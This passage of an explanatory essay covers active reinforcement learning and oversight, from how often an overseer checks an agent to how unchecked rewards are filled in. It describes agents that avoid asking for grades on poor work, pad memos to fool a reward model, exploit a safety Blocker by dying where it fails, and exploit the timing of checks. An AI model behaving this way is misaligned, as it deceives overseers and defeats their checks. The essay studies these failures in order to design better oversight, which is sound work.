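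The overseer is better placed to decide when to check the reward if it changes because of her own decisions or events she follows, such as a court ruling that makes a line of argument obsolete. If the change is common across firms, a developer whose assistant works at 100 of them may be better placed still, because it can count how often grades shifted at other firms. The agent is better placed when it sees signs of a change in its work, such as complaints from several clients in the same week.

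Telling an agent that rewards can change may not be enough. In Navarro and Newell's experiment, warning players that the machines could change had no detectable effect in the first game among those who saw identical sequences. By the third and fifth games, players who had experienced changes behaved differently from those who hadn't, even on identical sequences. A written warning may likewise have little effect on a language model whose training never included changing rewards.

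Sometimes neither side knows that the standard has changed. The lawyer may gradually become a harsher grader without noticing, and the assistant would see only that its grades were falling. She could check by regrading a few of last year's memos without looking at their old grades. If they score lower now, she has become harsher.

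## When the agent meets situations unlike those it asked about

The answers an agent got from its overseer can all still be correct and yet be a poor guide to its next task. Suppose the senior lawyer would give last year's memos the same grades today, but the firm has just taken on its first merger clients. The reward rule is the same, though the assistant learned it from other kinds of file. This is distribution shift, where the situations an agent meets differ from those it learned from. The assistant can also cause the shift itself by doing something new, such as drafting memos from a database it has never searched.

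The remedy for changing rewards, asking again when the last answer is old, doesn't fit this case well because the timing of those queries has nothing to do with when the merger files arrive. Christiano instead requires a learner that picks its own queries to recognise that its context has changed and start asking again. A learner that could do this reliably could safely go long periods without a query, but one that can't will handle the merger files like ordinary ones.

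### Confidence computed from old cases

Most learners that choose their own queries ask when their uncertainty is high. But they calculate that uncertainty from a model fitted to old cases, and such a model can assign very low uncertainty to a case for which it has no evidence.

Suppose the assistant decides between narrow and wide memos by counting the documents in the client's file. No file so far has held more than 100 documents. Narrow memos were better for files of fewer than 50, and wide ones for larger files. The assistant has fitted a logistic regression, a standard classifier, which gives the probability that a wide memo is better as

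p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 50)/5))

where x is the number of documents. This probability is 0.5 at 50 documents, 0.88 at 60 and 0.9997 at 90. The assistant asks for a grade only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, which means files of 44 to 56 documents. With each grade, the lawyer notes which method would have been better.

The merger clients send 200 to 300 documents, including all the relevant case law, so a narrow memo would earn 7 points and a wide one only 6. At 200 documents, p differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. The assistant therefore writes wide memos for all the merger clients and never asks about them. It becomes more certain the further a file is from the old ones. If 200 of the next 1,000 memos are for merger clients, it loses one point on each, or 200 points in total.

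A larger query budget wouldn't help, because the assistant would use every query on files of 44 to 56 documents. It would quickly learn if the boundary moved from 50 to 55, but it would learn nothing about files of 200.

Now suppose that each memo also has a 2% chance of being picked at random for grading. The lawyer would expect to grade about four of the 200 merger memos this way, with a 98% chance of grading at least one. If one grade is enough to correct the assistant, it loses about 49 points on merger memos instead of 200. Each random grade subtracts 5 points, so the 20 or so across all the memos subtract about 100, and the firm ends up about 50 points ahead. If only 50 of the thousand memos were about mergers, random grading would lose more points than it saved.

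*Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) examines this weakness in classifiers trained on continuous streams of data. The usual strategies ask about the cases the model finds most uncertain, which cluster around the decision boundary, so the learner may miss changes further away. One of the paper's strategies varies the uncertainty threshold to spread the labelling budget over time. Another adds random variation to that threshold, so the learner sometimes asks about cases it is fairly sure of. A third, called Split, combines uncertainty-based queries with random ones. No strategy was best in every case, but the two with a random element usually worked well.

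Their problem is broader than the law firm's because the right answer for the same case can also change in a drifting stream. Choosing cases by uncertainty can still find better ones than choosing at random when the data have changed only slightly, though this advantage tends to shrink as the data change more.

### Asking after the mistake

The assistant in the example uses a very crude model, whereas a neural network trained on images might notice when something looks different. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test. The reward rule stayed the same, but the agent had learned to run right, and it would jump over a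 coin in the middle of the level and keep going.

At any step of the test, the agent could ask an expert to choose the action, so a query returned advice about what to do rather than a reward. The expert was a second agent trained on the new levels. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often. Five of the methods measured uncertainty from the agent's action probabilities. One of these asked whenever the most likely action had an unusually low probability.

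All five did better than never asking, but they mostly asked too late. The agent usually asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle.

Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than these five methods, which relied on the agent's own uncertainty. It also roughly matched the best results from an anomaly detector, a separate model that flagged unusual observations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random queries worked well because they brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent could go wrong, so the result doesn't show that random queries are good at finding misplaced coins.

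Trinh and colleagues also trained rules for when to ask on the test levels themselves, which a designer usually couldn't do because the new situations aren't known in advance. These rules far outperformed every other method, which shows that much better timing was possible. With one rule, which used the image on the screen, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With another, which used only the agent's internal representation of the image, the agent asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time) than when it was absent (13.4%), and it tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

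Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. Running right had always earned the reward, so the agent could learn to earn it without tracking the coin. No measure of uncertainty based on that representation can detect that the coin has moved. The experiment covers one game and one training algorithm, but any learner that ignores details its past rewards didn't depend on could fail in the same way.

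In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) have since built YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem that covers several kinds of environment. The agent trains without interacting with the expert, then has to decide when to hand over control in environments that have changed.

### A person first, then a classifier

An older experiment tried putting all the human checks at the start, with a learned substitute afterwards. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and block any action that was about to cause a disaster. They defined the disasters themselves:

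- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers;
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

The person watched every frame for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

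Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. The Blocker prevented every disaster in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong, the Blocker also stopped an agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Its first version kept deaths low early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't prevent this, probably because the position looked too different from its training examples.

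Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average rate fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, which is a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight but still one death in every 10,000 frames.

The agent's own learning took it into situations that the person hadn't labelled, even though the game and the definition of a disaster stayed the same throughout the run. The agent scored higher when it found situations where the Blocker failed, and the Blocker had no way to call the person back. An overseer who checks only at the start of a run like this sees how the agent behaves before it has learned to exploit the Blocker's failures.

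In Pong, the Blocker was still needed after the agent had learned to avoid disasters, because the trained agent still attempted about one disaster in every 100 episodes. Saunders and colleagues concluded that, as the agent kept learning, it periodically forgot that these actions were bad. When they switched off both learning and the random choice of actions, the attempts stopped.

The experiment also shows why early labels are cheap. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

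time = seconds per label × observations per disaster × disasters needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of disasters took a person 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, because each observation took 0.8 seconds and an untrained agent tries something disastrous about once in every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid disasters and tried one only about once in every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent like that would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

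Early labels can't cover dangers that appear only later, though. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

One suggestion is that the overseer could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it approaches a new one. But for every new kind of disaster, the rule for calling the overseer back must either block the action or make sure that the overseer is watching.

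### Asking when a case is far from earlier ones

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that a rule of this kind works under certain conditions, which is the best theoretical support for letting an agent's own sense of unfamiliarity trigger its queries. The agent in the paper can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. It never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. In each round, its action has some chance of avoiding an irreversible disaster, and it has to avoid disaster in every round. An agent with a 99.99% chance in each of 10,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them, so the total risk has to be small, not just the average risk per round.

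Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor tends to zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case disaster becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would always avoid it.

The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't learn from the mentor's answer in one section which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it will be wrong in about 45% of all rounds. Even if a wrong action causes disaster once in 40,000 times on average, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through the million rounds without a disaster.

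The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm then has two parts:

1. An ordinary learning method predicts what the mentor would do. It learns from queries made at random with a fixed probability.
2. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar earlier case in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

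The random queries limit how many wrong predictions the agent makes. The distance rule limits the harm from each one, because the agent acts without asking only when the mentor took the same action in a similar case. In the law firm, the assistant would ask about the first merger file, even if its classifier was certain, because a file with 200 documents is far from any it had asked about.

As the run gets longer, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds with a query both tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where one action can permanently change which situations the agent meets later. In these tasks, the average reward the agent loses compared with the mentor also tends to zero.

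The limit on the total risk of disaster tightens slowly as the number of rounds grows. In the simplest case, where one number describes each situation, the agent makes at most about 330 mistakes over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.33. Over a trillion rounds, it makes at most about 21,000 mistakes, each adding at most a millionth, for a total of at most about 0.02.

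### What the guarantee assumes

The central assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*, is that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. They give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity, and a better measure would treat the two spots as very different.

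The agent doesn't have to know how such a measure works, but it must be able to calculate the distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody knows how to build. In CoinRun, for example, if an agent's representation leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle may look just like one from training.

The law firm's assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the merger clients send 80 to 100 documents instead of 200 to 300. The assistant has already asked about files of that size, and the lawyer told it to work widely. If it compares files only by size, the distance is close to zero, so it acts alone and gets every merger memo wrong. A random check could still catch this. (Whether language models can tell when they are on unfamiliar ground is a separate question.)

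Another difficulty is that the agent needs more queries when situations take more numbers to describe, because it needs more cases before every new one is close to an old one. With the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose, the agent makes a random query in each round with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions, or separate numbers, that describe a situation.

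| Dimensions | Random queries over 10,000 rounds | Random queries over 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% |

The distance rule adds to these queries. Halving the random rate requires a run 16 times as long in one dimension and about four million times as long in ten. A description of a legal file would probably need many more than ten dimensions, so the assistant would ask about nearly everything. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Their agent begins with no knowledge, and they expect that starting it with existing examples could considerably reduce the number of queries.

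The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent acts. If the lawyer's standards change, a case can be very close to an old one and still need a different action, so the distance rule won't trigger a query. The agent must see everything relevant about its situation and know in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Even then, the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it will be careless if the mentor is.

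The algorithm also makes some queries at random, regardless of how familiar a case looks to the agent. The designer sets the probability of a random query before the run begins, and it stays the same throughout the run, so the overall query rate never falls below it. This probability tends to zero only in the sense that it is set lower for longer runs. In a one-dimensional run of a million rounds, the agent still has a 3.2% chance of making a random query in the final round. Queries triggered by distance become rarer during a run as the agent's past queries cover more of the possible cases, unless the firm keeps taking on clients unlike any it has had before.

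## Whether an agent gains by not asking when its reward would be low

An agent may stop asking for its reward to be checked because it is overconfident, because it has learned that each query lowers its score, or because it predicts a low reward. Whether it gains by not asking in the last case depends on the value the training procedure uses in place of an unchecked reward.

Under the objective of active reinforcement learning, an agent gains nothing by hiding a low reward. Suppose the law firm's assistant has written a tax memo that deserves a 2. The memo adds 2 points to the total whether or not the lawyer grades it. Asking subtracts c, as it would for a memo that deserves a 9, so the assistant has no more reason to hide bad work than good work. It only has to decide whether the grade would teach it enough to justify losing c.

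But a training procedure can't add up grades that nobody gave. It has to use an imputed reward, v. If the assistant asks for a grade, the procedure records the grade minus c, and otherwise it records v. Apart from anything the assistant might learn, asking improves its recorded score only if

expected reward − c > v

### Three ways to fill in a missing grade

This example uses four invented memos whose true grades average 6, and it assumes the assistant can predict those grades. The procedure subtracts 1 point for each query. With the earlier deduction of 5 points, even a perfect memo would score only 5 after a query, so with v = 6 the assistant would never ask. The last column uses a reward model that rates the contract and tax memos at 9 and the lease and patent memos at 5.

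| Memo | True grade | Score if the assistant asks | v = 0 | v = 6, the average | v = the reward model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 9 | 8 | Asks | Asks | Skips |
| Lease | 8 | 7 | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Patent | 5 | 4 | Asks | Skips | Skips |
| Tax | 2 | 1 | Asks | Skips | Skips |

With v = 0, the assistant would hide only memos that deserved less than 1 point. Zero is the lowest score on a scale from 0 to 10, but if the lawyer could give −10 for a serious error, the assistant would gain by leaving every memo with such an error ungraded.

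If v, the reward assigned to an ungraded memo, equals the average reward, the assistant shows the lawyer its good memos and hides the rest. Discarding ungraded memos can have the same effect, because many training methods adjust the policy in proportion to how far a reward is above or below average. Under these methods, neither an average reward nor a discarded memo changes the policy.

The problem gets worse if the firm calculates the average from the grades it has seen. After the assistant hides the patent and tax memos, the visible grades are 9 and 8, which average 8.5. The assistant would now get 8 for the contract memo if it asked and 8.5 if it didn't, so it stops asking altogether. The firm then records 8.5 for every memo, while the true average is still 6.

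If the assistant's reward for an unchecked memo is the reward model's estimate, it asks for a grade only when the model underrates the memo by more than 1 point. It asks about the lease memo, and the firm can use the grade to raise the model's estimate. It doesn't ask about the tax memo, which the model rates at 9 and the lawyer would rate at 2. Retraining the model on requested grades therefore corrects its large underestimates but not its overestimates, including the most damaging ones.

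The assistant can also choose how to write. Suppose a careful tax memo deserves an 8 and the model correctly predicts an 8, while a memo padded with confident boilerplate deserves a 2 but the model predicts a 9. The assistant then gets its highest recorded score by padding the memo and not asking. Over 100 memos, the procedure would record 900 points for work that deserves 200, when careful work would have deserved 800.

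### Skipping without any intention to hide

Training can teach an agent not to ask when its reward would be low, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose the assistant starts by asking for grades at random, and the procedure fills in 6 for ungraded memos. If asking earns a 1 on tax memos and an 8 on contract memos, training makes the assistant ask less often on tax memos and more often on contract memos. The assistant needs only some cue that goes with low grades, such as the word "tax" in the request.

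Even when asking carries no penalty, an agent can still have an incentive not to ask. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three places, A, B and C, where the agent can check its reward without penalty. A round trip between B and C gives +1 one way and −1 the other, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B gives +2 and −10, for a total of −8. If the agent treats unseen rewards as zero, it can check the +2 but not the −10, and the worse trip then appears to be worth 2 points.

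This was also tested in a grid of nine cells. The goal gave 1 point, some cells gave −10, and asking to see the reward for a step deducted 0.2. A learner that counted unseen rewards as zero walked through the penalty cells without asking and asked only at the goal. The inequality predicts this, because asking scores 0.8 at the goal and −10.2 on a penalty cell, while not asking scores 0. The learner settled on this behaviour in all 100 runs. It was a table of numbers with an update rule, so it could not represent an intention to conceal anything.

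This is experimental evidence for the case v = 0. The results above for the average and for the reward model's estimate are calculations from the same inequality.

Researchers also worry that an agent might manipulate its training deliberately. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "exploration hacking", in which an agent strategically withholds its best answer so that further training won't change its behaviour. Whether this occurs in practice is one of the agenda's research questions. If an agent rarely asks about its poor work, the overseer can't conclude from that alone that it is acting strategically, because ordinary reinforcement would produce the same pattern.

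### Monitored Markov decision processes

The learner in the grid failed because it treated a missing reward as a fact about the task. Parisi and colleagues designed their framework, the Monitored Markov decision process, to keep the two apart. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with several steps: a set of states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving between states, and the rewards. The monitored version has two such processes:

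- The *environment* is the task itself, with its own states, actions and rewards.
- The *monitor* determines what the agent sees. It has states, such as whether a sensor is on, and actions, such as asking for a reward. It also has its own reward, which is often a cost.

At each step, the monitor shows the agent either a number or a blank. The agent aims to maximise the sum of the environment's rewards and the monitor's rewards, including those it never sees. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can always ask to see the reward, the request always works, and each request subtracts c from the agent's total reward. In the general framework, a request can fail, the agent may have to walk somewhere and press a button before it can see the reward, and the monitor may show a distorted reward.

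Parisi and colleagues illustrate the framework with a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not learn to avoid negative feedback by staying away from the owner or breaking the sensors.

Treating the owner's complaint on coming home as a delayed penalty instead can fail, because the water may dry before the owner gets back, or the robot may spill it only where the owner won't notice. Without a complaint, the robot learns that the spill did no harm. In the monitored version, the environment's reward doesn't depend on the monitor's state, so a robot that has spilled water once in front of its owner can infer that spilling is bad in an empty house too.

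Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling blanks in three versions of the grid:

| Treatment of a blank | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Count it as zero | To ignore penalties that it didn't have to see |
| Skip the update | To rely on monitoring all the time |
| Keep separate value estimates for the task and the monitor | The best policy in two of the three grids |
| Fill it in from a reward model | The best policy in all three |

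Skipping the update when the agent didn't query its reward led it to query too often here, although skipping it can make an agent hide poor work under other training methods. This agent keeps separate values for each action with and without a query. If it never updates the value for acting without a query, that value stays at its starting point.

The success of the reward model is consistent with the tax memo example because, in the version that Parisi and colleagues prove correct, the learner uses the model's estimate at every step, whether or not it asked. A query only improves the estimate. If the law firm did this, a padded tax memo would score 9 without a query and 8 with one, and so would a contract memo. Asking would lower the score by 1 point regardless of the true grade, so the assistant would have no special reason to hide its bad work.

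The agent would also have no immediate reason to ask, and without continued exploration, an early overestimate could last forever. The proof deals with this by assuming that the agent keeps exploring, so that it eventually tries everything both with and without monitoring and sees every reward repeatedly. The proof also assumes that every reward is visible under some circumstances and that the monitor shows either the true reward or a blank.

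Scoring checked and unchecked work in the same way may also fail if training rewards the assistant for its total over a long run. A grade of 2 would lower the model's estimate for later tax memos, so an assistant that planned ahead could gain by never letting the lawyer see one. (This follows from the arithmetic. The grid experiments didn't test it.)

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Some rewards may never be visible, however long the agent explores. For example, the robot's owner might never watch it water the plants. Parisi and colleagues call two worlds indistinguishable if the agent has the same chance of making the same observations in both, whatever it does. If no single policy is best in all the worlds that the agent can't tell apart, no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best one.

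They suggest that the agent then choose the policy whose expected total reward in the worst of those worlds is highest. In practice, the agent assumes that every permanently hidden reward is as low as possible. If the firm had a kind of memo that nobody was allowed to grade, the assistant would avoid writing it whenever it had an alternative. This would sacrifice some good work, but the assistant could never gain by hiding its bad work.

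It is difficult for an agent to know which rewards are permanently hidden. If it assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen, it will be reluctant to try new actions, including ones whose rewards it could have observed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* solves this with two kinds of episode. In one, the agent acts on what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest. In the other, it looks for rewards it has never seen.

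The search fades as attempts fail. After n tries without seeing a reward, the agent puts the chance of seeing it on the next try at no more than

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how persistent the agent is. With β = 3, this upper limit is 26% after ten failed tries and 3% after 100.

The paper proves that the agent comes close to the best worst-case policy in all but a limited number of steps, and that this number is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing a visible reward. In the proof, the agent runs a fixed number of searching episodes, all at the start, which is another front-loaded schedule. In the experiments, the number of searching episodes instead grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes so far. In base 2, that would mean about ten searching episodes in the first 1,000 and 20 in the first million.

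In one test, a grid had cells with a reward of −10 that the agent could never observe. The algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. A rival algorithm started with random guesses about the hidden rewards, never observed anything that could correct them, and kept entering the cells. The paper adds that the rival would have learned to avoid the cells if its initial guesses had been pessimistic. The test also favored pessimism, because the hidden cells were as bad as the first algorithm assumed.

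Larger tasks need a reward model that can generalise, but the model can generalise wrongly. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tested a simulated robot that watered plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. When both halves held the same plants, the robot watered them properly on both sides. Another test added cacti to the right half, with a one-point penalty for watering them. The robot had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

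This shows that a reward model's overestimates can persist where nobody checks them and can lead the agent to act badly. It doesn't show an agent choosing to avoid checks, because what the robot could see depended on its position in the room.

The paper's remedy is a milder form of pessimism that uses 500 reward models trained from different random starting points. These models tended to disagree about unfamiliar plants. A cautious policy repeatedly drew ten of them and planned for the worst result any of the ten predicted. The original policy watered one unfamiliar kind of plant four times per episode on average, and the cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often. The cautious policy also watered the ordinary plants slightly more often than the original did. This caution helps only where the models disagree, so it would not correct an error that all 500 shared.

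### Scoring silence harshly

Assuming the worst about unseen rewards can also give an agent a reason to have its work checked. If the law firm scores every ungraded memo at the worst plausible value, the assistant gains by asking for a grade on any memo that would score higher.

The firm can start with v above the worst value. Suppose nobody has asked for any grades yet, and the firm sets v to 6, the average of the four memos. The assistant then gains by asking about the contract and lease memos. The two ungraded memos now average 3.5. If the firm lowers v to 3.5, the assistant gains by asking about the patent memo, which scores 4 after the query cost. That leaves the tax memo, and the firm lowers v to 2, its true grade. The assistant still doesn't ask, because asking would score 1, but it no longer gains a higher score than the memo deserves by staying silent.

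Economists call this the unravelling argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The sellers with the best goods disclose first, buyers think less of those who stay silent, and the next best then have a reason to disclose. The result depends on conditions that an overseer may not be able to meet:

- The agent must be able to predict its reward.
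- Silence must not have an innocent explanation, such as a lawyer who was away that week.
- The overseer must know how good the silent cases are on average, or be willing to assume the worst.

For the law firm, the larger problem is that the argument relies on the assistant asking about nearly everything. If the lawyer had to grade all 1,000 memos, she would lose the savings that selective queries were meant to bring. If she capped queries at 40, the other 960 memos would get the worst score regardless of quality, and the assistant would learn nothing from them about whether to work narrowly or widely.

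The plant-watering robot gives some evidence of this excess. In a version where the robot lost 0.2 points each time it asked to see its reward, an agent that counted unseen rewards as zero learned to ask at every step. Asking made sense when it watered a dry plant, which gave 1 point, but it also asked when it wasn't watering anything, which the simple inequality doesn't predict. An agent with a reward model soon stopped asking and earned close to the best possible return.

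### Random checks and large penalties

An overseer who can't afford to grade everything can check at random and punish what she finds. Suppose bad behaviour gains the agent g points when nobody checks and loses it F points when somebody does. If the overseer checks a share p of cases, the behaviour doesn't pay as long as

p × F > (1 − p) × g

| Share of cases checked | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
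| 50% | 1 × the gain |
| 20% | 4 × the gain |
| 4% | 24 × the gain |
| 1% | 99 × the gain |

In the tax example, a padded memo scores 9 instead of 8 if nobody checks it, a gain of 1 point. If the lawyer checks it, it scores 2, a loss of 6 points. That loss deters padding only if she checks more than one memo in seven. If she checks 4% of memos, the loss has to exceed 24 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 10 without an added penalty.

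William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, builds a training scheme on this calculation, which he traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The overseer needs only a method that has any probability above zero of detecting a forbidden action. The agent's penalty for a detected action is inversely proportional to that probability, so any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

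His example is an AI system that writes critical essays using a library. The overseer wants to prevent plagiarism but can read only a few of the books, so she compares each essay with a random selection. If the library has 10,000 books, she reads 100, and the essay copies from one of them, she has a 1% chance of finding the source. A penalty of 100 times the gain from copying would be just enough to offset that gain on average.

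Saunders points out that an agent may be too cautious when it isn't sure whether an action is forbidden. For example, it may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable, because that essay is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident. The agent also gains by choosing actions that would be harder to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. Saunders would prefer the agent to minimise the chance that it is doing something forbidden, whatever the chance of detection. For that, the overseer needs to know how likely detection is in each case, which Saunders admits is hard to work out. A conservatively low estimate still deters actions that the agent knows are forbidden, and reduces some of the excessive caution.

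Saunders supports the scheme with reasoning and toy cases, and he assumes that the agent understands how the penalties work. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives may not understand this. If the lawyer checks 4% of memos, there is a 44% chance that the first 20 padded memos all go unchecked, and each unchecked one makes the agent more likely to pad again. A very large penalty may also never reach the agent at full size. Parisi and colleagues mention that designers commonly clip rewards to between −1 and 1, which would turn a penalty of 99 points into a penalty of 1.

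Large penalties also make the overseer's mistakes more harmful, because a careful memo that she wrongly marks as padded would lose the same 24 points or more. Checking more often allows smaller penalties but takes more of her time. Even without an added penalty, the firm would eventually learn from the grades on randomly chosen memos that its reward model overrates padded ones.

### A separate reward for honest reporting

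Another approach is to reward the agent for admitting faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early trial of a method for training models to admit when they have disobeyed instructions or taken shortcuts. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, the confession, and training rewards the confession only for honesty.

The model keeps whatever reward it earned for the main answer. OpenAI's alignment blog compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect the reward for doing so, and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour.

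The law firm example shows why the separation matters. The reward model gives a padded tax memo a 9. If admitting the padding led the lawyer to replace that score with a 2, the assistant would lose 7 points by admitting it. If instead the 9 stands and an honest report earns 1 more point, the assistant gets 10 points for admitting the padding and 9 for a denial that the grader recognizes as false.

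This works only if the grader can tell an honest report from a false one. If the grader also accepts a false claim that the memo has no faults, that claim earns the same point as an admission. OpenAI argues that models are less likely to game a reward for honesty than an ordinary task reward. It hypothesizes that this training will produce maximally honest confessions.

The confession alone does not discourage padding, because the padded memo still scores 9. The lawyer could use confessions to decide which memos to grade, and so spend her time on overrated work that the assistant would otherwise not ask her to check. But if she then changed those memos' scores, the assistant would again lose points for admitting a fault. She could instead keep the old scores and use the new grades only to correct the reward model. The assistant would then keep its score on the current memo, but if it were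 trained on its total score over a long run, it would still lose points on later memos.

A model can also report only the faults it can detect. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had no internal record of where the coin was, so it would have had nothing to report.

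## How often the overseer should ask

An agent can't report a fault it hasn't detected, so the overseer has to make some checks whether or not the agent asks for them. Each check takes an hour of the senior lawyer's time, and each one she skips gives a fault longer to do damage. The best rate depends on how often faults occur, how much damage they do while nobody notices them, and how much time a check takes.

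### A square-root rule

Suppose the overseer queries each round at random with probability e. Queries then subtract an average of c × e points per round. In each round there is also a small probability, h, that something changes and the agent starts to lose L points a round. The loss continues until a query reveals the change, which takes 1/e rounds on average. Each change therefore costs about L/e points, and the overseer wants to minimise

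cost per round = c × e + h × L / e

A higher rate means more spending on queries and smaller losses from changes. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

e = √(hL/c)

With h = 0.0001, L = 0.5 and c = 5, this gives a rate of about 0.0032, or one round in 316. Over 10,000 rounds, queries and unnoticed changes together cost about 316 points. An agent that nobody checked would lose about 1,840 points on average, if the first change lasted until the end of the run. (This is simple calculus on invented numbers, with no experiment behind it.)

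The square root makes the best rate fairly insensitive to each input. If a query costs four times as much, the overseer should ask half as often. If changes are ten times as likely, she should ask about three times as often, or once in 100 rounds. This insensitivity helps because she will rarely know h precisely. If her guess is four times too high or too low, the total cost rises by only 25%. If it is wrong by a factor of 100, the total cost is about five times the minimum.

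Asking too often is as harmful on average as asking too rarely by the same factor, but asking too rarely is harder to notice. An overseer who asks ten times too often sees the waste every week, while one who asks ten times too rarely may see nothing wrong for years and then lose about 1,600 points because of a single change.

The rule assumes that one query is enough to reveal a change. At the law firm, where grades for similar memos vary by about 2 points, the lawyer might need nine grades to distinguish a real decline from noise. The best rate then rises by a factor of √9, or three, to about one round in 105. Even at that rate, collecting nine grades would take her about 950 rounds on average.

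The formula also assumes that changes are much rarer than queries. Otherwise, a new change often arrives before anyone has noticed the last one, and the formula counts the loss twice. Correcting for this lowers the best rate to √(hL/c) − h, which falls to zero when h reaches L/c (0.1 in the example). Once h is that high, asking is never worthwhile, as with an option that flips very often.

Finally, the rule works only for long runs. Over 1,000 rounds, it gives about three queries, but a single query halfway through is better. There is a 5% chance that a change has occurred by then, and finding it saves 0.5 points in each of the remaining 500 rounds. The query therefore gains 12.5 points on average, or 7.5 after subtracting 5 points for the query itself. Three evenly spaced queries would gain a net average of only 3.75 points, because the later ones leave too few rounds to benefit from finding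 a change.

### Fixed or random timing

An overseer who queries at fixed intervals notices changes sooner, on average, than one who makes the same number of queries at random. With one query every 100 rounds, a change is equally likely to fall anywhere between two queries, so the average delay is about 50 rounds and the longest is about 100. If each round instead has a 1% chance of a query, the average delay is about 100 rounds, and one change in 20 goes unnoticed for more than 300. The average delay is longer, even though queries are 100 rounds apart on average in both cases, because random gaps vary in length and a change is more likely to fall in a long one.

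Because fixed intervals halve the delay compared with random queries, the overseer can ask less often. In the example, the best interval is 447 rounds, and the total cost is about 29% lower than with random queries.

She could also query at one random moment in each block of 100 rounds. The delay then averages about 58 rounds and is always less than 200. But after the query, the agent can infer that nobody will check the rest of the block. The lawyer could prevent this by not revealing which memo she graded until the block ends.

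These calculations assume that the agent doesn't exploit the timing of the checks, as an assistant that counted to every 25th memo could.

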